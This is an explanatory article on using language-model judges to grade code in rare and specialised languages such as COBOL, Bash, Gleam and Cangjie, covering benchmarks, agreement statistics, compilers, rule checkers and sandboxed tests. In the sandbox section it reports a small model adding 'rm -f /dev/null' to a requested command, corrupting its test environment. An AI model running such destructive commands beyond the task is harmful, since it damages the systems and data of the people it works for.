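# Using language models to grade code in rare and specialised programming languages

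## Language-model judges and programming languages with little public code

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. The practice, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge, has spread quickly in software development because models now produce more code than people have time to review and a judge can grade a program without running it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of judges in software engineering: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025, up to August. In 27 of them, the judge graded generated code.

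A judge model learns about a programming language largely from the code and documentation in its training data. Python has millions of public projects. COBOL, a business language from 1959 that still runs critical systems, has far fewer, and a language used only inside one company may have none. In other fields, such as system administration with the command language Bash, public code exists, but much of the difference between good and bad work comes from specialist habits that nobody has written down.

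### What a judge receives and returns

Take a small Bash task: delete the log files under `/var/log/app` that are more than 30 days old. A model answers:

`find /var/log/app -name "*.log" -mtime 30 -delete`

The command runs without an error message, but it is wrong because `-mtime 30` selects files whose age in whole days is exactly 30 and leaves everything older on the disk. The usual form is `-mtime +30`. A language-model judge may overlook the missing plus sign, which an experienced administrator will spot.

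He and colleagues define a judge as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

judge(type of grading, criteria, candidates, reference) → (verdict, explanation, feedback)

The reference, the explanation and the feedback are optional. In single-answer grading, the judge receives the task, one command and a criterion such as "does the command do what the task asks?" It returns a score, such as 1 to 5, or a label such as "correct". In pairwise grading, it receives two commands, such as one with `-mtime 30` and one with `-mtime +30`, and picks the better one. Because this only ranks the commands, the judge still names a winner when both lack a plus sign the task requires, unless its instructions allow it to reject both. Anyone who needs to know whether a command is safe to run therefore needs a single-answer verdict. Pairwise choices can also be swayed by the order of the two answers, a weakness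 known as position bias.

A judge can also work with or without a reference, which is a solution known to be correct. Reference-free grading relies on the task description alone. In the Bash example, a reference would place `+30` in the prompt, where the judge could compare it with the candidate. But correct programs can look different. A command that ends in `-exec rm {} +` instead of `-delete` removes the same log files. He and colleagues warn of "solution fixation", in which a judge marks down valid code because it differs from the reference. An earlier version of their review cites an experiment with GPT-3.5 in which a reference did not generally improve the grading of code. Models have improved greatly since then, and the result is weak evidence about a judge with little knowledge of the language, for which the reference may be the only correct example available.

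### High-, low- and no-resource languages

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, sort programming languages by how much code a model is likely to have seen. High-resource languages fill the public repositories from which developers draw training data. Low-resource languages appear there in much smaller amounts. No-resource languages are those of which a model has seen virtually nothing, typically because they are new or belong to one company. The three researchers counted public repositories on GitHub, the largest host of open code, on 2 July 2025:

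| Language | Class | Public GitHub repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | high-resource | 21,500,000 |
| Java | high-resource | 18,700,000 |
| R | low-resource | 981,000 |
| Lua | low-resource | 517,000 |
| Haskell | low-resource | 155,000 |
| Julia | low-resource | 81,000 |
| Racket | low-resource | 22,200 |
| Gleam | no-resource | 2,900 |
| MoonBit | no-resource | 400 |

The middle class, low-resource languages, includes both R and Racket, although R has 44 times as many repositories. Which languages belong in the bottom class depends on the date. In March 2024, the latest training cutoff that Giagnorio and colleagues could establish for the models they tested, GitHub had only 560 repositories for Gleam and seven for MoonBit. The training data of a model trained in 2026 presumably includes more code in both.

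Other researchers define low-resource languages differently. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) uses the TIOBE popularity index and classes TypeScript and Shell as low-resource, along with Racket and Elixir. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, include Rust, which has 3.5 million developers by the estimate they cite. *CangjieBench* (2026), a set of tasks in the young language Cangjie, objects to calling Lua and R low-resource because they have long histories and still appear in training data, so the label understates what models know. A result for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages the researchers tested. Repository counts also miss the code that companies keep private, which includes much of the world's COBOL.

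A domain-specific language is built for one kind of task. Verilog describes circuits, Ansible configures servers, and Lean expresses mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Not all such languages are rare. Joel et al. left SQL, the database query language, out of their survey because researchers had already studied it so heavily. Even when a language is common, its conventions may make code hard to grade. Joel et al. note that Ansible specialists care about the order of entries, the naming of modules and industry standards, which tests may not catch. He et al. make a similar point about teams, whose preferences on style and architecture are often unwritten. A company's in-house language can have almost no public code as well as house rules that no outsider has read.

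### Three shortages at once

Someone who uses a language model to grade Python code can catch its mistakes with the help of test suites, published solutions, and the many programmers who can review a sample. For a rare language, all three tend to be scarce.

Models write worse code in languages with less public code, and they probably grade it less well too. Joel and colleagues conclude that scarce data and specialised subject matter make it hard to use models as judges in these languages, or to train models on what experts value. Their conclusion rests more on argument than on measurement, since their table of automatic metrics lists only one study that used a judge. Even a model that can solve a task may misjudge someone else's solution to it, as He and colleagues point out.

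Reference solutions and tests are scarce too. Researchers usually package them as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check the answers. Joel and colleagues searched more than 27,000 publications from January 2020 to May 2024, kept 111 on rare and domain-specific languages, and found that several of those languages had no standard benchmark. Many more benchmarks have appeared since, but they are still concentrated in a few languages. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, counted 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, some covering several languages. Of these, 409 cover Python, 229 Java and 160 C++. Benchmarks also concentrate on certain kinds of work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, looked at 178 benchmarks and found that about 61% deal with writing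 the software, 5% with working out its requirements and 3% with its design. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, list the languages of 12 well-known benchmarks, only two of which include COBOL. Demand can change this fairly fast, as with Rust, for which Cao and colleagues found 27 new benchmarks in 2024 and 29 more in 2025, but a similar increase seems unlikely for a language that only one bank uses.

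Making new tests takes people who know the language. Giagnorio and colleagues translated three benchmarks into Gleam and MoonBit, using ChatGPT for the first drafts. The draft tests needed major repairs because ChatGPT did not know the languages, and two of the researchers went through them by hand. For Gleam, the language's creator also agreed to check 50 random tasks, which few projects could arrange, and found style issues but no major errors.

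A less obvious drawback of translation is that the researchers had to drop tasks too specific to the original language, since these had no counterpart elsewhere. The remaining tasks cover only what programming languages have in common, so a judge could do well on them without knowing anything about the peculiarities of Gleam or COBOL. For domain-specific languages, even running a test can be laborious. Verilog needs a circuit simulator, and Bash commands need an isolated environment where a wrong deletion does no harm.

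General programmers or paid crowds can grade Python, but Joel and colleagues found that grading work in specialised languages calls for chemists, hardware engineers or researchers in formal proof. Expert grades are scarce even for common languages. Studies of judges typically rely on only a few hundred graded samples, as He and colleagues complain, with 450 in one study and 420 in another. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven specialists at IBM graded models' explanations of 25 pieces of COBOL. No two specialists graded the same piece, so nobody could tell how far they agreed with one another or how far a judge should be expected to agree with them.

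Each shortage makes the others worse. A team without tests turns to a model judge but cannot check it without experts, and the lack of public code is a reason to think this judge especially needs checking. Research on human languages faces the same problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) started from 650 papers that mention model judges and found only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Researchers in those 33 studies tended to trust the judges too much and mostly relied on a single judge model. The survey left out programming languages, so it offers a parallel rather than direct evidence about code. Its warning still carries over easily, since judges may be least reliable in the programming languages where a lack of experts makes them most tempting to use.

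### The circular evaluation loop

Relying on a language-model judge can lead to what Fandina and colleagues call a "circular evaluation loop". Suppose a bank wants a model that writes COBOL. It has no tests for the tasks, and its few COBOL programmers are busy, so the team uses a judge to score three candidate models. The judge misses one kind of fault, such as a field too short for the amount it has to hold, which makes COBOL drop the leading digits without warning. The model that makes this mistake most often loses no points for it and gets the highest score. The team deploys that model and trusts it because of its score, then later cites that trust as evidence that the judge is reliable.

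In this scenario, the team uses no outside check, such as a test run or an expert's grade. A second judge would help only if it had different gaps in its knowledge, and two models trained on the same small amount of public COBOL may well share the same gaps. If the team then trains a new model on the programs that passed, that model learns the fault as good practice. Fandina and colleagues present the loop as a risk, not as a documented accident, but a team short of time could ordinarily take every one of these steps.

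### Counting a judge's errors

Breaking the loop takes some programs whose correctness is known from tests or from experts. With those in hand, one can lay the judge's verdicts beside the truth. Here is an invented example with 100 programs:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Faulty programs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

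The true pass rate is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, here 76 of 80, or 95%. The false pass rate is the share of faulty programs that it accepts, here 12 of 20, or 60%. A good judge has a high true pass rate and a low false pass rate, but this one accepts most faulty programs as well as nearly all correct ones.

Plain agreement hides the problem. The judge is right about 76 correct and 8 faulty programs, which makes 84%, and that sounds respectable until one notices that a judge that accepted everything would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

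κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.84, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number of programs at random. The judge accepts 88% of programs and 80% are correct, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728, and kappa is about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything gets 0. For comparison, the human annotators who classified benchmarks for Cao and colleagues reached kappas between 0.76 and 0.92 with one another.

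The two pass rates have an advantage over kappa when the language changes, because kappa also depends on the share of programs that are correct. Suppose the same judge, which accepts 95% of correct programs and 60% of faulty ones, grades a model that gets only 20 programs in 100 right in a rare language. It accepts 19 of the correct programs and 48 of the 80 faulty ones. The judge therefore passes 67% of the programs when only 20% work, and nearly three quarters of those it passes are faulty. Kappa drops to 0.19, although the judge is no worse at telling correct code from faulty code. In practice its pass rates may also vary between languages, which is a reason to measure them separately for each.

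He and colleagues also caution that agreement statistics in general were designed for human raters, whose errors are partly random, while a model's errors are consistent and reproducible. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge missed the 12 faulty programs in the table for 12 unrelated reasons or because it repeatedly overlooks one kind of fault. Someone has to read the 12 programs to find out.

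## Deciding what compilers, tests and fixed rules can settle

A team can avoid many of a judge's errors by asking it fewer questions. Compilers, fixed rules and tests give the same verdict every time, and none of them depends on how much COBOL was in a model's training data. The first decision is therefore how much to leave to a judge. Teams working in a rare language usually still need one, because each of these checks covers only part of what people mean by correct code, and most of them take more work than they do for Python.

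If the Bash command that should delete old log files has `-mtime 30` in place of `-mtime +30`, it is still valid Bash and breaks no common rule. The fault only shows when somebody runs the command on a directory that holds, say, a 40-day-old log file and checks whether that file is gone.

### Parsers and compilers

A parser checks whether code follows the grammar of its language. A compiler also checks, for example, that the program declares every variable it uses. Nobody could run code without one or the other, so even a company's own language has one, and using it as a check takes little work. For Bash, `bash -n` checks a script's syntax without running it. In Lean, the compiler checks the whole proof, but not whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. In most other languages, successful compilation is weak evidence of what the code does.

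Compiling is weak evidence that a program is correct. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* (Gordon-Hall, 2024) introduced COBOLEval, a benchmark of 146 small COBOL tasks, and reported scores for several models of the time. GPT-4's programs compiled 48% of the time and passed all their tests on roughly one task in ten. CodeLlama-34B, an open model, compiled 79% of the time but solved only 2% of the tasks, so ranking the two by compilation rate would have put the worse model first.

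In *COBOLAssist*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied why COBOL programs written by language models fail to compile. They collected 876 programs by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and mAInframer-34B, a model tuned for COBOL, and two annotators sorted the 980 compilation errors by type. Wrong program structure accounted for 35.1% of the errors, compared with 19.8% in a 1974 count of human programmers' errors. Another 17.2% were misused built-in functions, a category missing from the human count. A typical example is `WS-N MOD 2`, which resembles the syntax of other languages, instead of the `FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)` that COBOL requires.

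The benchmark may have caused some of the structural errors. COBOLEval's prompt puts the section for data shared with other programs before the section for the program's own variables. This is the reverse of COBOL's order, and the test software swaps them back afterwards. One of the errors Dau and colleagues show is a program that contains the shared-data section twice.

COBOLAssist repairs programs by returning the compiler's messages to the model and letting it try again, up to three times. GPT-4o's compilation rate rose from 41.8% to 95.9% and its pass@1 from 16.4% to 29.5%, so more than two thirds of the programs that now compiled still failed a test. When GPT-4o repaired mAInframer-34B's programs, 97.9% compiled and 11.7% passed. Both models date from 2024, and current ones very likely write better COBOL. But the compiler check may become less useful for grading as models improve. Once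 a coding model can call the compiler itself, nearly everything it submits will compile, so the check will no longer separate good programs from bad ones.

A failed compilation can mislead too. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) gathered 40,829 COBOL files from GitHub to train a COBOL model. Only 31,492 compiled, even after up to three rounds of repair by GPT-4o. Public COBOL often follows an outdated dialect or lacks its copybooks, which are shared files of data definitions. A program compiled on its own may therefore fail only because a copybook is missing.

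### Rules for known faults

A rule-based checker searches code for faults that somebody has already described. For example, ShellCheck, a checker for Bash, warns about an unquoted variable that would split a file name at its spaces. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) counts a script as fully correct if it passes `bash -n`, raises no ShellCheck warning and passes its tests. Rules are attractive where experts are few, because an expert writes a rule once but has to review each program separately. However, rules only catch faults that the expert thought of beforehand.

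*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM makes extensive use of such rules to grade a model that rewrites COBOL in Java, one paragraph (a named block of COBOL code) at a time. Simple rules first check that the output is not empty, does not repeat itself endlessly and parses as Java. Other rules compare the Java with the COBOL. If the COBOL reads or changes a variable, the Java must do so too, and each call to another paragraph needs a matching method call. For calls to databases and to CICS, IBM's transaction software for mainframes, the system lines up the two sequences of calls with an algorithm that biologists use to align proteins, which shows where the model left out calls, invented them or gave them the wrong parameters.

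These rules are rarely wrong about what they report, but they can miss errors. Comparing how often each variable appears produced too many false alarms, so the rules require only one matching use. Java code that reads the right variables but adds them up wrongly would pass. IBM therefore adds a judge, which scores each translation from 1 (no meaningful attempt) to 7 (accurate and idiomatic). Its prompt lists things to ignore, such as a missing EXIT statement, because people had found false complaints in the judge's explanations.

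In a worked example, the researchers put three faults into a COBOL paragraph translated into Java. The variable rule found that the Java code refers to a customer number by a name it never declares. The CICS rule found that the call to abort the program requests a memory dump, which the COBOL version suppresses. The judge missed both faults and described the abort call as equivalent to the original. It correctly reported that the code catches the wrong type of exception, which no rule covered, but it also reported a problem that did not exist. It gave the translation a 5, meaning mostly accurate with minor errors.

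A single example, edited for the paper, cannot show how often the rules and the judge each catch what the other misses. But the two also disagreed on one set of programs when IBM compared two translation models. The model that did better on the database and CICS rules got the lower score from the judge. Froimovich and colleagues treat such a conflict as a reason for a developer to read the code, which seems a good use of scarce expertise.

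### Carrying tests over from Python

Tests check behaviour, but only on the inputs they include. Rare languages have few test suites, so researchers translate them from Python, as Giagnorio and colleagues did for Gleam and MoonBit. They first dropped tasks that make sense only in Python, 6 of 161 in the HumanEval benchmark and 27 of 399 in MBPP, another benchmark. Then they mapped Python's types and terms to those of the target language, including in the English task descriptions. In MoonBit, for example, a Python list becomes an `Array` and a Python array becomes a `FixedArray`. They gave ChatGPT these replacements and examples of good translations, ran a syntax check on the results and read them for errors.

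They turned to the tests only after that. They gave ChatGPT the original task, the corrected description and more examples, but its drafts still needed the major repairs already mentioned. Besides the review by Gleam's creator, two of the researchers later checked 346 translated tasks across nine languages and found 14 faulty descriptions and two faulty tests. Five of the faulty descriptions came from the source benchmark. Both faulty tests, one in R and one in Lua, came from a task that passes binary and hexadecimal numbers to a function. The translation had changed those numbers to decimal. An error rate of about 4% is low for comparing coding models, but it matters more when the tests are used to evaluate a judge, because a good judge may not be wrong much more often than that.

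COBOL is further from Python, and the translation loses more. COBOL has no variable-length text or lists, so COBOLEval gives every text 100 characters, every list room for up to 100 entries and every whole number ten digits. It leaves out tasks that use Python's dictionaries, which have no easy counterpart in COBOL. The public repository, zorse-project's *COBOLEval*, includes a program that automates the conversion. Each task has six tests on average. For each test, a small calling program fills in the inputs, runs the solution and writes the result to a file.

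These tests leave out much of what COBOL is used for. They use binary floating-point numbers for decimal fractions, whereas a bank would normally store money in a fixed-length decimal field. A program could therefore pass COBOLEval even if its author, human or model, did not know how COBOL treats an amount too long for its field. Scores on these small tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other COBOL work. The larger COBOL-Coder model of Dau and colleagues solves 49% of COBOLEval but only 4% of COBOLCodeBench, another COBOL benchmark.

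Compiler test suites can sometimes supply native tests. The NIST COBOL85 suite contains several hundred programs that check whether a compiler follows the 1985 standard. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) reuses it to grade translations into Python, giving the original and the translation the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The people who maintain a company's in-house compiler may well have a similar suite.

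### Running code in a sandbox

Most benchmark tasks ask for a function that returns a value. Scripts and business programs mostly change things, such as files, databases or the settings of a device. To grade them, someone has to build a safe copy of the environment they run in and inspect it after the run. The copy must be isolated because generated code can damage the system it runs on. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was asked for a command to remove empty folders. The model added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a file that Linux programs use to discard output, and this corrupted the isolated environment.

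The sandbox also has to resemble the machine where the code will run. Linux normally has the GNU versions of the shell tools and macOS the BSD versions, which differ in their options. *QuoteBench* (2026) replayed identical commands under both. Scores differed by at most 3.6 points for six of eight model configurations, and by 7.1 to 12.5 points for the other two. A grader that tests on Linux may approve a command that fails on a Mac.

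Mainframe programs are the hardest to isolate. IBM can run code on real mainframes, yet Froimovich and colleagues found running translations less useful than any other check. If a program has ten paragraphs, each with a 90% chance of being right, the whole program has only about a 35% chance of working (0.9¹⁰), and a failure doesn't show which paragraph is wrong. Testing the paragraphs separately would require an environment for each.

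A team at American Express has since avoided the need for a mainframe by running both the COBOL and its Java translation on ordinary computers (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*). Stand-ins for files, database queries and CICS calls return prepared answers. The system compares which paragraphs ran, the order of outside calls and the final values of the variables. On the largest program, which has 4,114 lines, the Java matched the COBOL in all 166 test cases after a series of repairs. The team points out that this shows the Java is compatible, not that it is correct, because it has to reproduce the old program's bugs as well.

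In a sequel, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, applied a similar comparison to a program of 33,429 lines. Coding agents proposed the inputs, and fixed software decided whether a test counted. The resulting 849 tests covered 78.1% of the program's branches and led to 61 repairs of the Java code, after which the two versions agreed on every test. The researchers then measured what such agreement is worth. They put 450 seeded faults into the Java, one at a time, and the tests caught 47.6% of them. Results varied greatly by kind of fault, even where a test did reach the faulty code:

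| Seeded fault | Reached by a test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Wrong sign in a packed decimal number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The tests caught missing steps but no rounding errors, which is a serious gap in financial software. Of the 32 missed faults the researchers examined, six did not change the program's behaviour, and the other 26 could be detected only with input values that no suitable test contained, such as amounts at the edge of a range. Better inputs could therefore close part of the gap. Until then, rounding is better checked by an expert, or by a judge that has proved able to spot such errors.

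Running all the tests takes about 12 minutes. The whole project took several weeks and used 203 million tokens, the units of text that models process, but this includes repairing the Java generator and the stand-ins, so it is unknown how much went into creating the tests. The team used the free compiler GnuCOBOL, which may behave differently from the mainframe's compiler. The main limitation is that the method needs an old program to compare with, which new COBOL code lacks.

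### Comparing with a reference

If a correct solution exists, a grader can compare the candidate with it. Comparing the text penalises valid alternatives, so it is better to run both and compare their effects. Even then, correct solutions can print different output. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report a directory's disk usage, but only the second includes a unit.

Westenfelder and colleagues combine execution with a language-model judge to grade NL2SH, the translation of natural language into shell commands. They run the reference command and the candidate in identical isolated environments, then give GPT-4 the task, both commands and both outputs, and ask it whether the candidate does the task. On 300 pairs of equivalent commands and 300 pairs of non-equivalent ones, GPT-4 was right in 95% of cases with the outputs and 76% without them. Almost all of the improvement was in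 the true pass rate, the share of equivalent commands that GPT-4 accepted, which rose from 51% to 91%.

The false pass rate was only about 1%, but the non-equivalent pairs were easy to tell apart. The researchers created them by shifting one column of their table by ten rows, so each candidate belonged to a different task. A command that lists users, for example, is easy to tell from one that measures disk space. Near misses such as `-mtime 30` and `-mtime +30` are a greater concern in grading, and this design did not set out to include them. Running the commands would not necessarily distinguish that pair. In a newly created environment no log file is a month old, so both commands would delete nothing unless someone who knew what the plus sign does had first added an old file.

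References need checking too. Westenfelder and colleagues began with 224 tasks from an existing benchmark, InterCode, and found 11 duplicates and another 102 tasks with errors in the task, command or environment. Their own test set of 300 tasks, with two correct commands each, took over 100 hours to write and verify, or at least 20 minutes per task. A judge can help find such errors. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), a model persistently disagreed with the recorded answer on 81 of 900 questions about whether two programs do the same thing, and the recorded answer was wrong in 17 of them.

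A mathematical proof that two programs are equivalent would cover every input. No method can prove equivalence for all programs, and Froimovich and colleagues considered such proofs impractical for COBOL and Java because the languages are so different. *IRONPROOF* (2026) attempts this for COBOL translated into Python, using automated logical reasoning, though its author declares a financial interest in the system.

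### Matching the check to the case

Some qualities of code don't affect what it does. For the COBOL-Coder study, Dau and colleagues asked experienced COBOL developers to rank solutions by correctness, readability and how well they followed COBOL practice. The developers preferred code structured like the production systems they knew, a quality that no test in COBOLEval measures. A team can build a rule-based checker for its written conventions, such as naming rules, but checking unwritten ones takes an expert or a language model given examples of them.

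Some claims in an explanation of code can be tested, even though the explanation itself cannot be compiled or run. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) extracts claims about behaviour from a model's description of a COBOL program and runs the program to check them. This method is less suited to judging whether the description explains why a bank needs the program or is clear enough for a newcomer to follow. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a single judge may lack a deep understanding of COBOL and has no correct summaries to calibrate against, and proposes combining several measures instead.

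The table lists the strongest practical check for each typical case and what that check leaves for a judge to decide. It lists rewritten mainframe code separately from new code because only rewritten code has an old program to run alongside it.

| Case | Strongest practical check | Left to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs alone, such as a Gleam function or a Bash command | Compiler or parser, then tests in a sandbox that resembles the target machine | Inputs that the tests miss; outputs that differ in form but may mean the same |
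| Mainframe code rewritten in another language | Running old and new versions with the same stand-ins, plus rules that match variables and calls | Faults that the test inputs do not trigger, especially in rounding; whether an old bug should stay |
| New code for a mainframe or a device | The target's own compiler, rule-based checkers, and tests with stand-ins or a simulator | Whether the code uses the real system properly and copes when it fails |
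| Style and convention | Rule-based checkers for written conventions | Readability and unwritten habits |
| Explanations of code | Running the program to check claims about its behaviour | Omissions, business purpose and clarity |

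## Checking whether the judge knows the language

The judge assesses whatever compilers, rules and tests cannot settle, so a team needs to know whether it understands the language. The team can make a first guess from the number of repositories in the language, and a better one by asking the model to write programs in it and running tests on them. Researchers have published scores from such tests for many rare languages. These scores are only indirect evidence of how well a model judges code, because writing code and judging it are different skills.

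### How well models write rare languages

Giagnorio and colleagues gave four models the same tasks in nine languages. Two of their three benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short exercises. The third, McEval-Hard, has 227 harder tasks, which they collected from an existing benchmark and translated into all nine languages. The models got no examples or documentation and tried each task ten times. Their pass@1 on McEval-Hard, in percent, was:

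| Language | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 78 | 89 | 71 | 70 |
| Java | 59 | 86 | 73 | 65 |
| R | 55 | 80 | 48 | 40 |
| Lua | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Haskell | 54 | 84 | 32 | 27 |
| Julia | 52 | 73 | 48 | 45 |
| Racket | 32 | 52 | 33 | 28 |
| Gleam | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The models scored about 59% to 89% in the high-resource languages, 27% to 84% in the low-resource ones, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. The low-resource range is so wide that the label predicts little about a model's score. In Haskell, o3-mini solved 84% of the tasks and Qwen 3 only 27%. Three of the four models also did better in Lua than in R, which has almost twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suspect that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. A team therefore has to test the particular model it plans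 to use.

On the two easier benchmarks, the models solved between 5% and 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit tasks, but some of those tasks require almost no knowledge of the language. One task is to compute the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the first line of the function, and the missing line, `return l * l * l`, would be the same in Java.

Most failures in the two no-resource languages were syntax errors, including about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the other languages, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where they made up about 30%.

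Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models the two languages. The results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on McEval-Hard show how much each method helped:

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar functions in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
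| Further pre-training on all public code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus weight transfer | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pre-training continues the model's original training, here on 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. It works on a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Weight transfer adds that ability afterwards. Its makers also publish a version of the same model that does follow instructions, so one can subtract the base model's weights from that version's and add the difference to the newly trained model:

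w<sub>new</sub> = w<sub>further trained</sub> + (w<sub>instruct</sub> − w<sub>base</sub>)

The subtraction takes almost no compute. Averaged over both languages and two models, further pre-training scored about 15% on McEval-Hard and weight transfer just above 25%. Weight transfer could be useful for building a judge, which has to follow grading instructions, but the experiment only measured how well the models write code. Weight transfer also requires a model whose weights are public.

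GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, trained on data that ended in October 2023, before Gleam's first stable release in March 2024. Their scores show how a model performs on a language that barely appeared in its training data, but they are a poor guide to a current model's knowledge of Gleam.

### What newer models can do

Cangjie, a language for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS, came out in 2024. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the 248 tasks of CangjieBench. GPT-5 solved 4.8% of them from the description alone. With a syntax summary of 2,146 tokens in the prompt, it solved 50.4%. As an agent that could read the documentation and run the compiler, it solved 66.9%, or 77.0% when it also had a Python solution to translate. Running it as an agent takes a lot of computing, about 390,000 tokens for each short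 task.

Without help, about 83% of the six models' failures came from using the syntax of other languages, such as Python's `for i in range(n)`. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the algorithm but cannot write it in Cangjie. GPT-5's results with the syntax summary support this for short functions, where about 95% of the programs that compiled also passed their tests. Only 59% of the whole classes that compiled passed, so errors other than syntax remained.

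When GPT-5 had the syntax summary but no compiler, adding a Python solution lowered its score on short Cangjie functions from 64.0% to 44.5%, because it carried over Python idioms that Cangjie rejects. A judge that compares Cangjie code with a Python reference may also confuse the two languages, although the study did not test judges.

Esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange, are a harsher test. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and programs in Shakespeare read like plays. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in each of five esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in the esoteric languages, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter. Including three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average. These scores probably exaggerate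 the difficulty of an ordinary company language, because Brainfuck would be hard even for a person with a manual.

Models do far better when they can run their code in an interpreter. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on four of the languages, allowing unlimited trial runs and three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

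The two strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck largely by writing Python programs that generate Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. In Sharma and Chopra's test, where GPT-5.4 had neither an interpreter nor the freedom to choose its method, it had solved only two. A judge that only reads a program is in much the same position, so an agent's high score is weak evidence of how well the same model would judge Brainfuck by reading it.

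General coding scores can't replace a test in the language itself. The six agents score within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real Python projects, but their scores on the esoteric languages span 88 points. A model's scores can differ widely even between popular languages. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) gave 24 open models the same problems in 12 widely used languages. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 71% in both Python and Rust, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 74% in Python and 48% in Rust.

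By late 2026, the best agents can write working programs in languages they have hardly seen, if they have documentation and a way to run the code. Models' own knowledge of these languages is much patchier. Newer models have already replaced most of those in the published comparisons.

### Why a judge has to predict what code does

Without test results, a judge has to work out what a program does before it can compare that with the task. For example, a COBOL program might copy an amount into a field too short to hold it. A judge that can work out what happens to the amount will mark the program as wrong. Any other judge can go only by how the code looks, with variable names that fit the task, a layout that looks like COBOL and a comment explaining that the program copies the amount. Language models are good at writing code that looks right, so its appearance is weak evidence that it works.

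Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025), in *SURGE*, measured how well 21 models predict a program's output without running it. Their benchmark has 1,160 problems, including 150 that compare seven languages. These are the shares of outputs that three of the stronger models predicted exactly when told to reason step by step:

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96% | 88% | 92% |
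| C and C# | 93% | 85% | 78% |
| C++ | 91% | 82% | 68% |
| Julia | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Java | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Rust | 65% | 85% | 65% |

All three models score highest in Python, but the ranking of the other languages does not follow the amount of public code in each. Two of the models, for example, did better in Julia than in Java. Each language has only about 20 programs, so a single program moves a score by around five points. The programs also differ between languages because McEval, their source, sets different tasks in each. The table is therefore better evidence that how well the models predict varies by language than it is of which languages are hardest.

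The differences were larger for programs with bugs, where the models had to predict the error message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages scored 62 out of 100 in Python, 21 in Java and 17 in C++, based on how many words they shared with the real ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute this partly to Python's clearer error messages, so a lack of knowledge of Java and C++ may explain only some of the gap.

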